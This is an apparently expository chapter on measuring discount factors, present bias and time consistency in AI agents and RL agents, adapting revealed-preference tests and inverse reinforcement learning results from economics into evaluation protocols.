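An efficiency index measures the size of a violation but not whether measurement error could have caused it. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2020) develops a statistical test for this. The test assumes that the recorded data differ from the true data by an unknown error, and checks whether some distribution of errors could make a whole population fit the model. It doesn't assume a formula for utility or require people to share a discount factor.

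Aguiar and Kashaev applied the test to Spanish households that reported their spending in four consecutive quarters. Of 185 single-person households, 84.3% failed Browning's exact test, but once Aguiar and Kashaev allowed for errors in reported consumption, they could not reject exponential discounting for this group (p = 0.166). Couples failed the exact test only slightly more often (89.8%), but exponential discounting was firmly rejected for them even after allowing for these errors. Aguiar and Kashaev suggest that combining two people's preferences explains the difference, since a couple can be time inconsistent even if both partners are exponential discounters.

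When every household in their simulations discounted exponentially but reported its consumption with error, the exact test wrongly rejected 79.4% of them.

The test must restrict the errors, because unrestricted errors could explain any data. For the Spanish survey, Aguiar and Kashaev assumed that households report their total spending correctly on average, even if they overstate some categories and understate others. When they assumed instead that the error in each quantity averages zero, they strongly rejected exponential discounting. How convincing it is when the test fails to reject the model therefore depends on how plausible the assumption about errors is.

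An AI agent's answers are recorded without error, but the agent might misread the interest rate, or decide on one division and output another. Aguiar and Kashaev compared these two kinds of error in an experiment where 154 people each made 50 choices between risky assets, and only 13% satisfied GARP exactly. They could not reject utility maximisation when they assumed that people misperceived prices but got them right on average. They did reject it when they assumed that people perceived prices correctly and made mistakes only when entering their choices. An evaluator can check for misreading directly by asking a language model to state how much each option pays and when.

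### Agents that answer differently each time

Many AI agents choose partly at random, and a language model may answer the same question differently each time it is sampled, so one set of answers is weak evidence of how the agent usually chooses. The evaluator should ask the agent each question many times, starting afresh each time so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. A hundred samples per question are enough to estimate how often the agent chooses each option to within about ten percentage points. If a language model's token probabilities are available, the evaluator may be able to calculate these frequencies directly.

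The evaluator can use the spread of the agent's answers as a benchmark for error, which the human experiments lacked. The evaluator can simulate exponential discounters whose answers vary by the same amount and find how much prices must change for each one's answers to fit exponential discounting. If the agent's answers require a larger change than those of 95% of the simulated discounters, random error of that size is unlikely to explain its failure.

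It might seem simpler to average the samples and test the result. This works reasonably well if the agent has one preferred division and its answers scatter evenly around it, but it can create a failure if the agent's preferences themselves vary. Suppose 70% of an agent's samples behave like an exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 and 30% like one with δ = 0.99, all with linear utility. The agent has 100 tokens to divide in each of two choices:

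- In the first choice, a token buys 1 unit now or 1.05 at the next step. The impatient samples take everything now and the patient ones wait, so the average is 70 units now and 31.5 later.
- In the second choice, a token buys 1 unit now or 3 units after 100 steps. Again only the patient samples wait, and the average is 70 units now and 90 later.

The averages fail the test because no single δ can be both at most 0.952, as the first choice requires, and at least 0.989, as the second requires. Yet every sample came from an exponential discounter. The averages also look like typical hyperbolic discounting, with impatience over short delays and patience over long ones. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) derives a general version of this result, in which averaging exponential discounting over a gamma-distributed discount rate gives a hyperbolic function. Taking the majority answer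 avoids the false failure here, but it hides the 30% of samples with a horizon ten times as long.

Testing the distribution of answers avoids both problems. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes the standard random utility model, in which the probability of choosing an option is the probability of drawing a preference that ranks it first. To test exponential discounting under this model, an evaluator lists every pattern of answers that passes the exact test and looks for a mixture of those patterns that reproduces the observed share of each answer. This is another linear program, whose unknowns are the weights on the patterns.

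The earlier design with four interest rates and two start dates has only 13 passing patterns. In each of them, an agent that waits ten steps for 25% more when the wait starts at step 50 also waits ten steps for 50% more when it starts at step 0. If the samples come from a mixture of exponential discounters, the share that wait in the first case therefore can't exceed the share that wait in the second, except by chance. Shares of 60% and 40% would rule out any such mixture unless chance variation in the samples explains the difference.

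Such a result still doesn't prove that the agent discounts in some other way. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), which concerns choice under risk, distinguishes agents whose utility function is random from agents with a fixed utility function and a random error added to the value of each option. The difference matters for discounting because delaying both rewards shrinks the gap between their values, so if the errors stay the same size, the odds of choosing either reward move closer to 50/50.

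The next table shows this for three agents with linear utility. The last two choose by a logistic rule, so they have a 73% chance of picking an option whose discounted value is one unit higher.

| Agent | Takes 110 at step 1 over 100 now | Takes 110 at step 31 over 100 at step 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Draws δ = 0.9 (73% of the time) or δ = 0.99 (27%) | 27% | 27% |
| Always has δ = 0.9, with added error | 27% | 49% |
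| Hyperbolic with k = 0.2, with added error | under 1% | 73% |

When both rewards move into the future, the agent with a fixed δ appears to become more patient, but it still chooses the later reward less than 50% of the time because it values the 100 more. The hyperbolic agent's share of later choices rises above 50%. With errors like these, an evaluator should therefore look for a reversal in the majority choice, not just a change in the shares.

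## Testing whether the agent keeps to its plans

Suppose that at step 0 an agent prefers 100 now to 110 at step 1, but prefers 110 at step 11 to 100 at step 10. Its preferences violate stationarity, but unless they are also time invariant, it may still keep its plan to wait. The budget tests can't show whether it will keep that plan either if the agent makes all its choices at once. An evaluator who doesn't want to assume time invariance has to offer the choice between 100 and 110 again at step 10.

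### Three questions at two dates

The three choices that served earlier to define stationarity, time invariance and time consistency can also test them:

- **Immediate choice.** At step 0, the agent chooses between 100 at step 0 and a later reward at step 1.
- **Plan.** At step 0, it chooses between 100 at step 10 and a later reward at step 11.
- **Follow-up.** At step 10, it chooses again between 100 at step 10 and a later reward at step 11.

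In each case the evaluator raises the later reward until the agent accepts it. The lowest amount the agent accepts is its switching point. Stationarity requires the immediate choice and the plan to have the same switching point. Time invariance requires the switching points of the immediate choice and the follow-up to match, and time consistency requires those of the plan and the follow-up to match.

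The next table gives the switching points of five agents with linear utility.

| Agent | Immediate choice | Plan | Follow-up | Property satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 111.1 | 111.1 | 111.1 | all three |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 120 | 106.7 | 120 | time invariance |
| Exponential, but δ drops from 0.95 to 0.9 before step 10 | 105.3 | 105.3 | 111.1 | stationarity |
| Average of δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.99, always measured from step 0 | 105.8 | 103.6 | 103.6 | time consistency |
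| Hyperbolic, but k drops from 0.2 to 0.1 before step 10 | 120 | 106.7 | 110 | none |

An evaluator who asked only the two questions at step 0 would misjudge two of these agents. The agent whose δ drops would look like a perfect exponential discounter, but it breaks its plans. The agent that averages two discount functions violates stationarity but keeps its plans. The more patient function has more weight in the average at later dates, so by step 10 the agent demands less for waiting one step than it did at step 0. If it started a new average with equal weights at step 10, its answer to the follow-up would be 105.8 and it would break some plans. Millner (2018) makes a similar point about groups, whose members can have different discount factors and still choose consistently together if the group's preferences need not be time invariant.

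Finding the agent's switching points gives more information than asking it to choose between two fixed amounts. If the later reward is always 110, each question has only two possible answers, so at least two of the three answers must match and no agent can appear to violate all three properties. The averaging agent would wait every time and appear to satisfy all three.

### Halevy's experiment

Halevy put these questions to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. In the main experiment, 117 students chose between $100 that day and each amount from $99 to $110, in steps of $1, a week later. They also chose between $100 in four weeks and the same amounts in five weeks. Four weeks later they made the second set of choices again, without seeing their earlier answers. They knew from the start that they would choose twice and that a coin toss would decide which answer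 counted. Halevy paid only a few students in each class, drawn at random afterwards, at these stakes, and paid the others from similar lists with $10 in place of $100.

The coin toss creates a possible problem, because a student who gives the same answer twice avoids the gamble. Halevy therefore ran a second version with 59 other students, who knew that there would be a second part after five weeks but not what it would contain. Only their later answers counted for those dates. The results for the $100 choices were similar:

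| Property satisfied | Main experiment | Surprise version |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Time invariance only | 10% | 10% |
| Stationarity only | 21% | 20% |
| Time consistency only | 13% | 5% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

About 48% of the students in the main experiment kept to their plans, as did 42% in the surprise version. These shares rise to 60% and 56% if we treat switching points $1 apart as equal, which allows for students who were indifferent at one of the amounts.

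A test at a single date would have misclassified 40 of the 117 students in the main experiment. Of these, 25 had stationary preferences but changed their plans, and 15 violated stationarity but kept their plans. Of the 61 students who changed their plans, 37 became less patient, as present bias predicts, and 24 became more patient. This split is not significantly different from an even one.

Halevy suggests that some students were short of cash. In the main experiment, 25 students refused every delayed amount in at least one of the two lists that offered $100 immediately, and only 4 of them had time-invariant preferences. Others may have doubted at first that the later payments would arrive.

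### New information and changed circumstances

A student who unexpectedly runs out of cash can have a good reason to change her answer. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show how widely this objection applies. One of their examples is a well-known experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead but only about 20% did so on the day.

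Time-consistent people could produce these numbers. Suppose that on the day, each person has an 80% chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility, and a 20% chance of having overeaten and preferring the healthy one by 5 units. Someone who doesn't yet know which will happen should choose the healthy snack, because 0.2·5 is more than 0.8·1. If 38% of people don't know and 62% do, then 0.38 + 0.62·0.2, or about 50%, choose the healthy snack in advance. On the day, 20% choose it. Everyone who switches moves to the unhealthy snack, and does so only because they have learned that they haven't overeaten.

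Strack and Taubinsky then consider an agent that maximises expected utility, has correct expectations and may learn something between the two dates. They prove that when there are two options, the data can rule out time consistency only if the agent reverses its choice every time. Even a 99% reversal rate is not enough, because if the sooner reward turns out better by 1 unit in 99% of cases, the plan to wait still made sense if waiting is better by more than 99 units in the other 1%. A similar result holds for dividing a budget between two dates. If an agent with concave utility plans an even split, its later choices rule out time consistency only if they all move the split in the same direction. Strack and Taubinsky knew of no study of revised choices with a reversal this complete.

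The difficulty remains even if we assume a formula for discounting. In another of their examples, someone plans to do half of a task at the earlier date but on average does 45% when that date comes. With a quadratic cost of effort, the estimate of β ranges from 0.56 to 1.53, depending on what the person is assumed to have learned and when.

One solution is to measure each option's value in a currency whose value does not change between the dates. Suppose someone choosing in advance would give up $1 of distant income for the healthy snack. On the day, they would pay $5 for it 20% of the time and $1 to avoid it 80% of the time. Their average price has fallen from $1 to $0.20. New information cannot explain the fall, because a time-consistent person's advance price equals the average of their later prices. This assumes that the snack doesn't affect the value of the money and that utility is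 linear over such small sums.

An evaluator could ask an AI agent, at step 0 and again at step 10, how much reward at step 200 it would give up to receive 100 units at step 10. With linear utility, β = 0.8 and δ = 0.999, the agent would give up about 121 units when asked at step 0, where β scales down both rewards and cancels. At step 10, β scales down only the step-200 reward, so the amount rises to about 151. Dividing the first amount by the second gives β. If events between steps 0 and 10 affect the value of the 100 units, the evaluator should use the average of the step-10 amounts.

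The other solution is to keep everything relevant the same between the dates. Strack and Taubinsky note that in a deterministic environment, a single strict reversal of an earlier choice is enough to reject time consistency. People's lives are rarely that predictable, but an evaluator can often control everything that happens to a software agent.

### Agents that foresee their own reversals

Economists call an agent sophisticated if it correctly predicts that it will break its plans, and naive if it expects to keep them. If the evaluator asks "What will you choose at step 10?", a sophisticated agent will predict its reversal, and its answer will match its later choice. The evaluator should instead ask for a choice that may bind the agent, as Halevy did.

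A sophisticated agent may also give up some reward to restrict its later options. Suppose that at step 0 the agent can accept a reward of 109 at step 11, or wait until step 10 and then choose between 100 immediately and 110 at step 11.

| Agent | Choice at step 0 | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.99 | keeps its options open | 110 at step 11 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2, naive | keeps its options open | 100 at step 10 |
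| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2, sophisticated | accepts 109 | 109 at step 11 |

The sophisticated agent gives up 1 unit to prevent a reversal, so no broken plan appears in its record. Strack and Taubinsky caution that such choices are a coarse measure. People sometimes accept restrictions by mistake, and someone who foresees their own reversals may still refuse a restriction to stay free to respond to news.

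Finding time inconsistency is harder if the evaluator has only a log of the agent's actions, because plans the agent abandoned never show up in them (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2023, *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*). *Nonparametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Blow, Browning and Crawford, 2021) nevertheless proposes a test for sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounting that uses only purchases, prices and interest rates. The test has the same inequalities as Browning's test for exponential discounting, but allows any sequence of numbers that rises over time in place of δ^(−t).

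Blow and colleagues applied the test to Spanish households and found that quasi-hyperbolic discounting explained spending significantly better than exponential discounting, even after allowing for its extra parameter. But passing the test does not show that a household broke its plans, because every exponential discounter with δ below 1 also passes, since δ^(−t) then rises over time. Blow and colleagues also prove that this kind of data cannot distinguish naive from sophisticated choosers.

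Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that the test also passes data that no sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agent could produce. In their example, an agent takes equal amounts at three dates, at prices of 4, 3 and 1. Let u′ be the utility of one more unit, which is the same at every date because the amounts are equal.

- At the second date, 1 unit costs as much as 3 units at the third. The agent is content with equal amounts only if u′ = 3βδ·u′, so βδ = 1/3.
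- At the first date, giving up 1 unit frees 4 tokens. The agent foresees that it will later spend them on 1 more unit at each of the other two dates. From the first date, those are worth (βδ + βδ²)·u′, or (1 + δ)/3·u′.
- The agent is content at the first date only if this equals u′, which requires δ = 2. The model does not allow δ above 1.

The agent would spend three quarters of the extra tokens at the second date. The data pass the test because this share is a free parameter in the test, and the equations hold when the share is three eighths, δ = 1 and β = 1/3.

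The same gap affects estimates of the horizon. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2025) prove in *Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that the test can accept δ = 1 even when only one, lower value fits the data. For example, an agent with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.9 would take equal amounts at prices of about 1.75, 1.39 and 1. Under the full model, only those values of β and δ fit these choices, but the test also accepts β = 0.72 and δ = 1, which puts no limit on the horizon.

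A tester can learn more from a log that covers several sets of options. The 2023 paper gives conditions for this case without assuming any discount function. Suppose the agent first goes left or right and then picks a reward. In one task, the left branch offers rewards a, b and c, and the right branch offers only a and b. In another task, the branches are swapped. If the agent takes the branch without c both times, and is never indifferent, it cannot be naive. Whatever it planned to take on the right in the first task was also available in the second, and whatever it planned to take on the left in the second was also available in the first, so a naive agent's two choices would contradict each other. A sophisticated agent could behave this way if it expects to pick c when the time comes and would rather not.

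### Asking copies of the same agent

The evaluator can save a software agent's complete state at step 0 and ask each question of a separate copy, so the answers can't influence each other. Halevy considered paying students for both their plan and their follow-up, but they might then have chosen differently the second time just to even out their payments. A copy that makes only one choice and receives what it chose has no payments to even out and no coin toss to hedge against.

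The follow-up is unnecessary for some agents. Suppose an agent is a fixed program, the question reads "100 now or 110 at the next step", and nothing else the agent can observe differs between steps 0 and 10. The immediate choice and the follow-up then have the same input, so the answers can differ only by chance. Time invariance therefore holds, and the two questions at step 0 are enough to test time consistency. But many agents have access to a clock, a memory or a log of recent events, any of which could change the answer.

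The following protocol adapts Halevy's design to such agents:

1. **Control the news.** Decide in advance everything that will happen up to step 11, including the agent's other rewards, and tell the agent at step 0. If some events must remain uncertain, ask for a separate plan for each possibility and use the one that matches what happens. Cohen and colleagues apply the same standard to people, for whom an unexpected medical bill can justify extra spending without any change in their plans for that situation.
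2. **Save the starting state.** Include the model's weights, its memory, its context (the text it is currently working from) and the environment. Ask one copy for the immediate choice and another for the plan, make both choices binding, and repeat this with new copies for each amount.
3. **Control for memory.** Run a copy that has not answered any question to step 10, save it again, and ask copies of it for the follow-up. Then repeat this with a copy that made a plan at step 0 and remembers it, but whose plan was not binding. If only the copies with the memory keep to the plan, they may be using the earlier answer as a commitment. Halevy notes that a student who memorised her answers could do the same and would count as consistent. The copies with the memory are the better guide to an agent that will have one in use.
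4. **Control for context.** By step 10, the agent's context may contain many pages of unrelated work. Add the same pages to another copy at step 0 and ask for the plan again. If this moves the plan's switching point to that of the follow-up, the added text can explain the change without any effect of the date.
5. **Control for model updates.** Use the same version of the model at both dates. If the developer has replaced it, ask both versions for a plan and a follow-up. An old version with δ = 0.95 and a new one with δ = 0.9 would each keep their own plans, but the new one would abandon the old one's plan to wait for 110. The deployed system would then be time inconsistent even though neither version is.
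6. **Control for chance.** If the agent's answers vary, compare shares across many copies. With 100 copies per question, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

If the copies at step 10 still disagree, a weaker form of Strack and Taubinsky's objection still applies, because each random draw might represent a different set of preferences. The evaluator can then ask for prices in units of a distant reward and compare the average prices at the two dates.

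## Testing reinforcement-learning agents

The developer of a reinforcement-learning agent usually knows its training discount factor, γ, having set it before training. This factor defines the objective that the learning algorithm optimizes. The trained agent's choices may fit a different factor, the revealed discount factor δ, or no single factor at all. An evaluator needs δ to predict how much the agent will give up for later reward.

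### Why the two factors differ

Developers often choose γ to help the agent learn rather than to match how much they care about later rewards. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained agents to collect 40 equal rewards on a grid and judged them mainly by the undiscounted total. Although training with γ = 1 would match that score exactly, the best results came from γ = 0.938 when the rewards were close together and 0.969 when they were spread out (horizons of 16 and 32 steps).

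Agents with the same γ can also learn different behaviour. In another of these tasks, a jackpot worth 36 points disappears after 2,116 steps. An agent that mixed value estimates for several discount factors learned to collect it in every run, while an ordinary agent with the same discount factor failed in some runs. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any diagnostic sign, so a developer may not notice such a failure.

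Limited planning can separate the two factors further. Suppose an agent uses γ = 0.99 but searches only 20 steps ahead. Its choices between rewards within 20 steps fit δ = 0.99, but it ignores any later reward, however large. Its discount weights add up to about 19 steps, compared with 100 without the search limit. An evaluator who tested only short delays would therefore overestimate its horizon about fivefold.

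An agent may also skip a distant reward because the episode will end before the agent can reach it. The jackpot task also included eight small rewards, which the mixing agent collected less reliably. Samiei and colleagues suggest that too few steps remained after the jackpot, but also that in several runs the agent had put most weight on unsuitable discount factors. The agent's actions would look much the same in either case, so an evaluator should leave enough time to reach every reward.

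Finally, the agent may generalise poorly from its training. If the larger reward was always on the right during training, the agent may have learned only to turn right, and it will look patient whenever the larger reward is there. Swapping the positions of the two rewards shows whether this has happened.

### Choices as routes

A fork in a maze can represent a choice between two rewards that arrive at different times. In one fork described by Samiei and colleagues, the left branch pays 10 at once and the right branch pays 200 four steps later. An exponential discounter with linear utility and discount factor δ goes right if 200·δ^4 is more than 10, which requires δ above about 0.473. The agent's choice at this fork therefore shows only whether its δ is above or below that value, and the evaluator has to vary the amounts or distances to learn more.

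Varying the amounts is harder than it sounds. Many agents never observe the size of a reward before they collect it. They learn what each place is worth from repeated visits, so changing an amount after training has no effect on their next choice. The evaluator can get round this in two ways:

- Train one agent on many forks with the amounts and distances visible in its observations, then test it on new combinations. This measures a single policy, but a failure may come from poor generalisation.
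- Train a new agent on each fork. This removes most of the problem of generalisation, but it measures the training method, since no single agent faces all the choices.

The position of the fork also matters, because it determines when the agent chooses. To test the agent's plan for a choice between 100 at step 30 and 110 at step 31, a maze needs two routes that separate at the start and never rejoin, so that the agent commits itself at step 0. To test the follow-up choice between 100 immediately and 110 one step later, a maze needs a shared corridor that leads to a fork at step 30. In the first maze, a door between the two routes at step 30 would let the agent revise its plan.

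Each route should lead to a single positive reward. In another fork from the same paper, the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50δ − 50δ², which exceeds 10 only when δ is between about 0.276 and 0.724. A very impatient agent goes left because the 50 comes too late, and a patient one goes left because it cares about the later loss, so a tester who sees an agent go left can't tell which kind it is.

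### Estimating δ from a switching point

Suppose the evaluator raises the later reward until the agent is indifferent between 1 unit now and 1.5 units after 4 steps. If the agent values reward linearly, then

1 = 1.5·δ^4, so δ = (1/1.5)^(1/4) ≈ 0.904,

which is a horizon of about 10 steps.

In practice the evaluator finds a range for δ. If the agent refuses 1.45 units and accepts 1.55, δ lies between about 0.896 and 0.911, and the horizon between 9.6 and 11.3 steps. The evaluator can then check the result at other delays. An exponential discounter with linear utility should switch to the later reward at about 1.22 units for a delay of 2 steps and at 2.25 units for a delay of 8.

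Estimating δ this way assumes that the learned policy treats utility as linear in reward, which training does not guarantee. With any choices between single rewards, the inferred δ depends on the assumed utility function. The same switching point would mean δ ≈ 0.951 and a horizon of about 20 steps if the agent acted as though its utility were √x, or δ ≈ 0.816 and about 5 steps if it were x². Checking other delays or doubling both rewards would not reveal that the assumed utility function was wrong. This error affects only the estimate of the horizon, so the evaluator can still test whether discounting is exponential by comparing switching points at different start dates.

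One way to check whether an agent's utility is linear is to offer it a choice between 1 unit for certain and a 50% chance of a larger amount, with both rewards delivered at the same step. If agents average utility over outcomes, as standard reinforcement-learning values do, one with linear utility switches to the gamble when the larger amount reaches 2 units, one with u = √x at 4, and one with u = x² at about 1.41.

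Developers who train agents on Atari games often clip every reward to between −1 and 1, which creates a more severe problem. An agent trained this way treats a reward of 1.5 as 1, so it takes the nearer reward at any delay and never reaches a switching point. Its choices would suggest extreme impatience even with γ = 0.99. Testers can avoid this by keeping every reward below 1.

### A resource to divide

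The evaluator can turn a convex time budget into an environment by giving the agent 100 tokens and two machines, one at the start and one ten steps later. If each machine gives 1 unit of reward per token, an agent that adds up reward linearly will spend all its tokens at the first machine, which is the corner problem again.

With an artificial agent, the evaluator can remove it by changing the machines. If each machine pays the square root of the number of tokens inserted, the agent gains from spreading its tokens, although it still values reward itself linearly. The best division satisfies

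(tokens at the second machine)/(tokens at the first) = δ^20,

because marginal reward is proportional to one over the square root of the tokens, and squaring δ^10 gives δ^20.

| Discount factor | Tokens at the first machine | Tokens at the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89 | 11 |
| 0.97 | 65 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 50.5 | 49.5 |

One division is then enough to estimate δ, though testing a patient agent requires a longer delay or more tokens. The linear program can use the same data, with tokens as the reward. It does not require the square root as an input, and its assumption of concave utility holds by design as long as the agent responds to reward linearly.

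### How a risk of termination imitates discounting

Many environments can end an episode early, for instance when the agent falls off a cliff. Suppose this happens with probability p at each step, whatever the agent does. It survives to collect a reward at step t with probability (1 − p)^t, so the reward's weight is

γ^t·(1 − p)^t = [γ(1 − p)]^t.

This is exponential discounting with δ = γ(1 − p). With γ = 0.99 and a 2% risk per step, δ = 0.99·0.98 ≈ 0.970, and the horizon falls from 100 steps to about 34. For the agent to wait 10 steps, the later reward would have to be about 35% larger, instead of about 11%.

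Choices made under one level of risk reveal only the product of the two factors. An evaluator can separate them by removing the risk, but only if the agent responds to the change. An agent that learned its values under a 2% risk may keep acting as if δ were 0.970 after the risk is gone. The evaluator should either retrain it without the risk or train it from the start with the level of risk visible to the agent.

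An uncertain risk has a different effect. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, build on a result that Sozou published in 1998. Suppose each episode has its own constant hazard rate h, which the agent cannot observe. It survives to step t with probability e^(−ht). If h follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of survival is

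∫ (1/k)·e^(−h/k)·e^(−ht) dh = 1/(1 + kt),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. An agent that has γ = 1 and faces this uncertainty therefore discounts hyperbolically.

This happens because surviving is evidence that the episode is safe. With k = 0.2, the expected hazard is 0.2 at the start but only about 0.029 for an agent that has survived 30 steps. At step 0, the agent therefore plans to choose 110 at step 31 over 100 at step 30, as the earlier hyperbolic chooser did, because the extra step of waiting adds little risk.

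Such an agent does not necessarily abandon its plans. If at step 30 it takes into account that it has survived so far, it discounts later rewards by 1/(1 + 0.029t), with t counted from step 30, and still waits for the 110. Its new weights are its original weights for the same rewards multiplied by a constant, which meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. An agent that restarts 1/(1 + 0.2t) at every step takes the 100 instead. Both agents give the same answers at step 0, so only the follow-up question can distinguish them.

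### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Economists study a similar problem called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and note that researchers often assume the discount factor is known. Without further restrictions, an agent's behaviour does not jointly determine its rewards, discount factor and beliefs.

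*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a strong version of this for agents with entropy regularisation. These agents receive a bonus for acting unpredictably, so they take every action with nonzero probability and better actions more often. For any such policy, any discount factor below 1 and any assignment of values to states, exactly one reward function makes the policy optimal and gives the states those values.

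Suppose an agent takes the long route 90% of the time and the short route 10%, and the bonus has a weight of 1. Suppose also that the reward for each action is the log of its probability, so entering the long route earns log 0.9 ≈ −0.105 and entering the short one earns log 0.1 ≈ −2.303. Counting the bonus, every state is then worth zero. Discounting a future value of zero has no effect, so the observed behaviour is optimal for every discount factor.

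A method that treats rewards as unknown cannot rule out this explanation, even though it is absurd when the evaluator has put 200 units of reward at the end of the long route.

Cao and colleagues also prove that the policies of two agents with the same reward function together determine the rewards up to a constant, if the agents have different discount factors and the environment is varied enough. The theorem requires the analyst to know both discount factors already, so it does not help to find them.

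In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) assume that several experts share one reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. In each of three small environments with three experts, they tried all combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination was consistent with any shared reward function. With two experts in the simplest environment, every combination was consistent with a shared reward function, and about 40% of the resulting reward functions predicted behaviour poorly in new tasks.

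More experts help because each one adds more equations than unknowns. Yao and colleagues' evidence comes from a search over three small environments and uses the experts' exact choice probabilities, so Rawat and Rust overstate the result when they cite it as showing that different horizons identify both rewards and discount factors. In the simplest environment, the faster of Yao and colleagues' two algorithms estimated the discount factors as about 0, 0.35 and 1, which had the right order but the wrong values.

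The economists Abbring and Daljord (2018) show in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* how to learn about a single decision-maker's δ from pairs of situations that differ in their future prospects but not in their immediate utility. An evaluator can create such a pair by lengthening one corridor of a maze, because the immediate reward for entering the corridor stays the same. The pair makes the model testable and narrows δ down to a finite set of values, at least if values near 1 are excluded. That set may contain more than one value, because δ solves an equation that can have several solutions. The fork with the late loss has the same problem, since an indifferent agent could have a δ of either 0.276 or 0.724.

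Present bias is harder to estimate. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find that such pairs can give a precise estimate of the product βδ but only rough estimates of β and δ separately, because the two are nearly interchangeable in the equations. They recommend looking for preference reversals instead, which can be done with the forks at two start dates.

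*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that, for non-exponential discount functions, the analyst also has to know how the agent handles its own inconsistency. In one example, an agent with the hyperbolic discount function D(t) = 1/(1 + t) can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise at the next step for −16, and receive a benefit of 30 one step later. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. Three types of agent with this discount function act differently, and only the naive one abandons a plan. It buys the membership and then goes home without exercising. A sophisticated agent never buys the membership. An agent that Skalse and Abate call resolute sticks to its original preferences, so it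 buys the membership and exercises.

Skalse and Abate then prove that even complete knowledge of an agent's policy doesn't determine its rewards well enough to predict what it would do with a different discount function. The result holds in nearly all environments with a maximum episode length, provided the two discount functions weight the next step differently. An analyst who assumes the wrong discount function may therefore infer rewards that fit everything the agent has done but mispredict what it will do elsewhere.

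The revealed-preference test avoids much of this ambiguity because the evaluator decides what the agent can collect and when.

| | Revealed-preference test on budgets | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | known amounts and dates | unknown, and possibly different in every state |
| Value of a reward | any increasing concave function, the same at every date | the inferred reward itself |
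| Random behaviour | none, unless the evaluator allows for error | often a specific formula for choice probabilities |
| Environment | the agent understands the options | the analyst knows how actions change the state |
| Discount factor | the test finds a range or rejects them all | usually fixed in advance |

Inverse reinforcement learning is more useful when the evaluator has only a record of ordinary behaviour and does not know the agent's goals. The two approaches are more alike when the analyst can run experiments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the analyst choose the environments where an expert is observed, much as an evaluator chooses budgets. It still assumes entropy regularisation and a reward function that is linear in its unknown parameters.

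### A proposed calibration

Simulated choosers can show whether a set of budgets would detect a given bias, but they make no learning errors. In the experiment proposed below, an evaluator could measure the effect of those errors by training agents with known discount functions and then testing them as if the functions were unknown.

The evaluator trains, say, 20 exponential agents at each of γ = 0.9, 0.97 and 0.99, and 20 hyperbolic agents at each of k = 0.02 and 0.2, starting each from a different random seed. The exponential agents need only a standard algorithm. For the hyperbolic ones, Fedus and colleagues describe a method that learns values for many exponential discount factors at once and combines them. It works because

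∫ (g^k)^t dg = 1/(1 + kt),

where g runs from 0 to 1. A hyperbolic discount function is thus an average of exponential ones with discount factors g^k.

A real agent has to approximate the integral using a finite number of values of g, which limits how far ahead it discounts hyperbolically. Here are the weights for k = 0.2 with ten equally spaced values of g from 0.05 to 0.95.

| Delay | True hyperbolic weight | Average of ten exponential weights |
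|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.333 | 0.332 |
| 30 steps | 0.143 | 0.140 |
| 100 steps | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| 300 steps | 0.016 | 0.005 |

The approximation is good for the first 30 steps but poor at 300. At long delays, only the largest of the ten discount factors (0.95^0.2, or about 0.990) matters, so the agent discounts exponentially. If the evaluator offered it choices only between steps 500 and 600, it would correctly pass the exponential test. The evaluator should therefore derive the correct answer for each agent from the weights that agent actually uses. The mazes should also have no branches after the first fork, because the averaging is exact only if all the learned values assume the same later actions.

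Each trained agent needs a counterpart that makes no learning errors. In a small maze, the evaluator can build one for each discount function by calculating the best actions exactly, then run the test on these exact agents first. If an exact hyperbolic agent passes, the interest rates are too far apart. If the exact agents all get the right result and the trained ones do not, the training is the cause.

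Small learning errors could greatly change the test results. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 chooses between a reward now and a larger one in 10 steps, and the evaluator offers every whole percentage of interest. An agent that has learned the values exactly refuses 10% and accepts 11%, which puts δ between about 0.9896 and 0.9905 and the horizon between 96 and 105 steps. An agent that overvalues the nearer reward by 2% refuses 12% and accepts 13%. Its horizon then appears to be between 82 and 89 steps, and the range for δ no longer contains the true γ. If it makes this error at only one of two start dates, it refuses 12% at that date and accepts 11% at the other, so it fails the exponential test.

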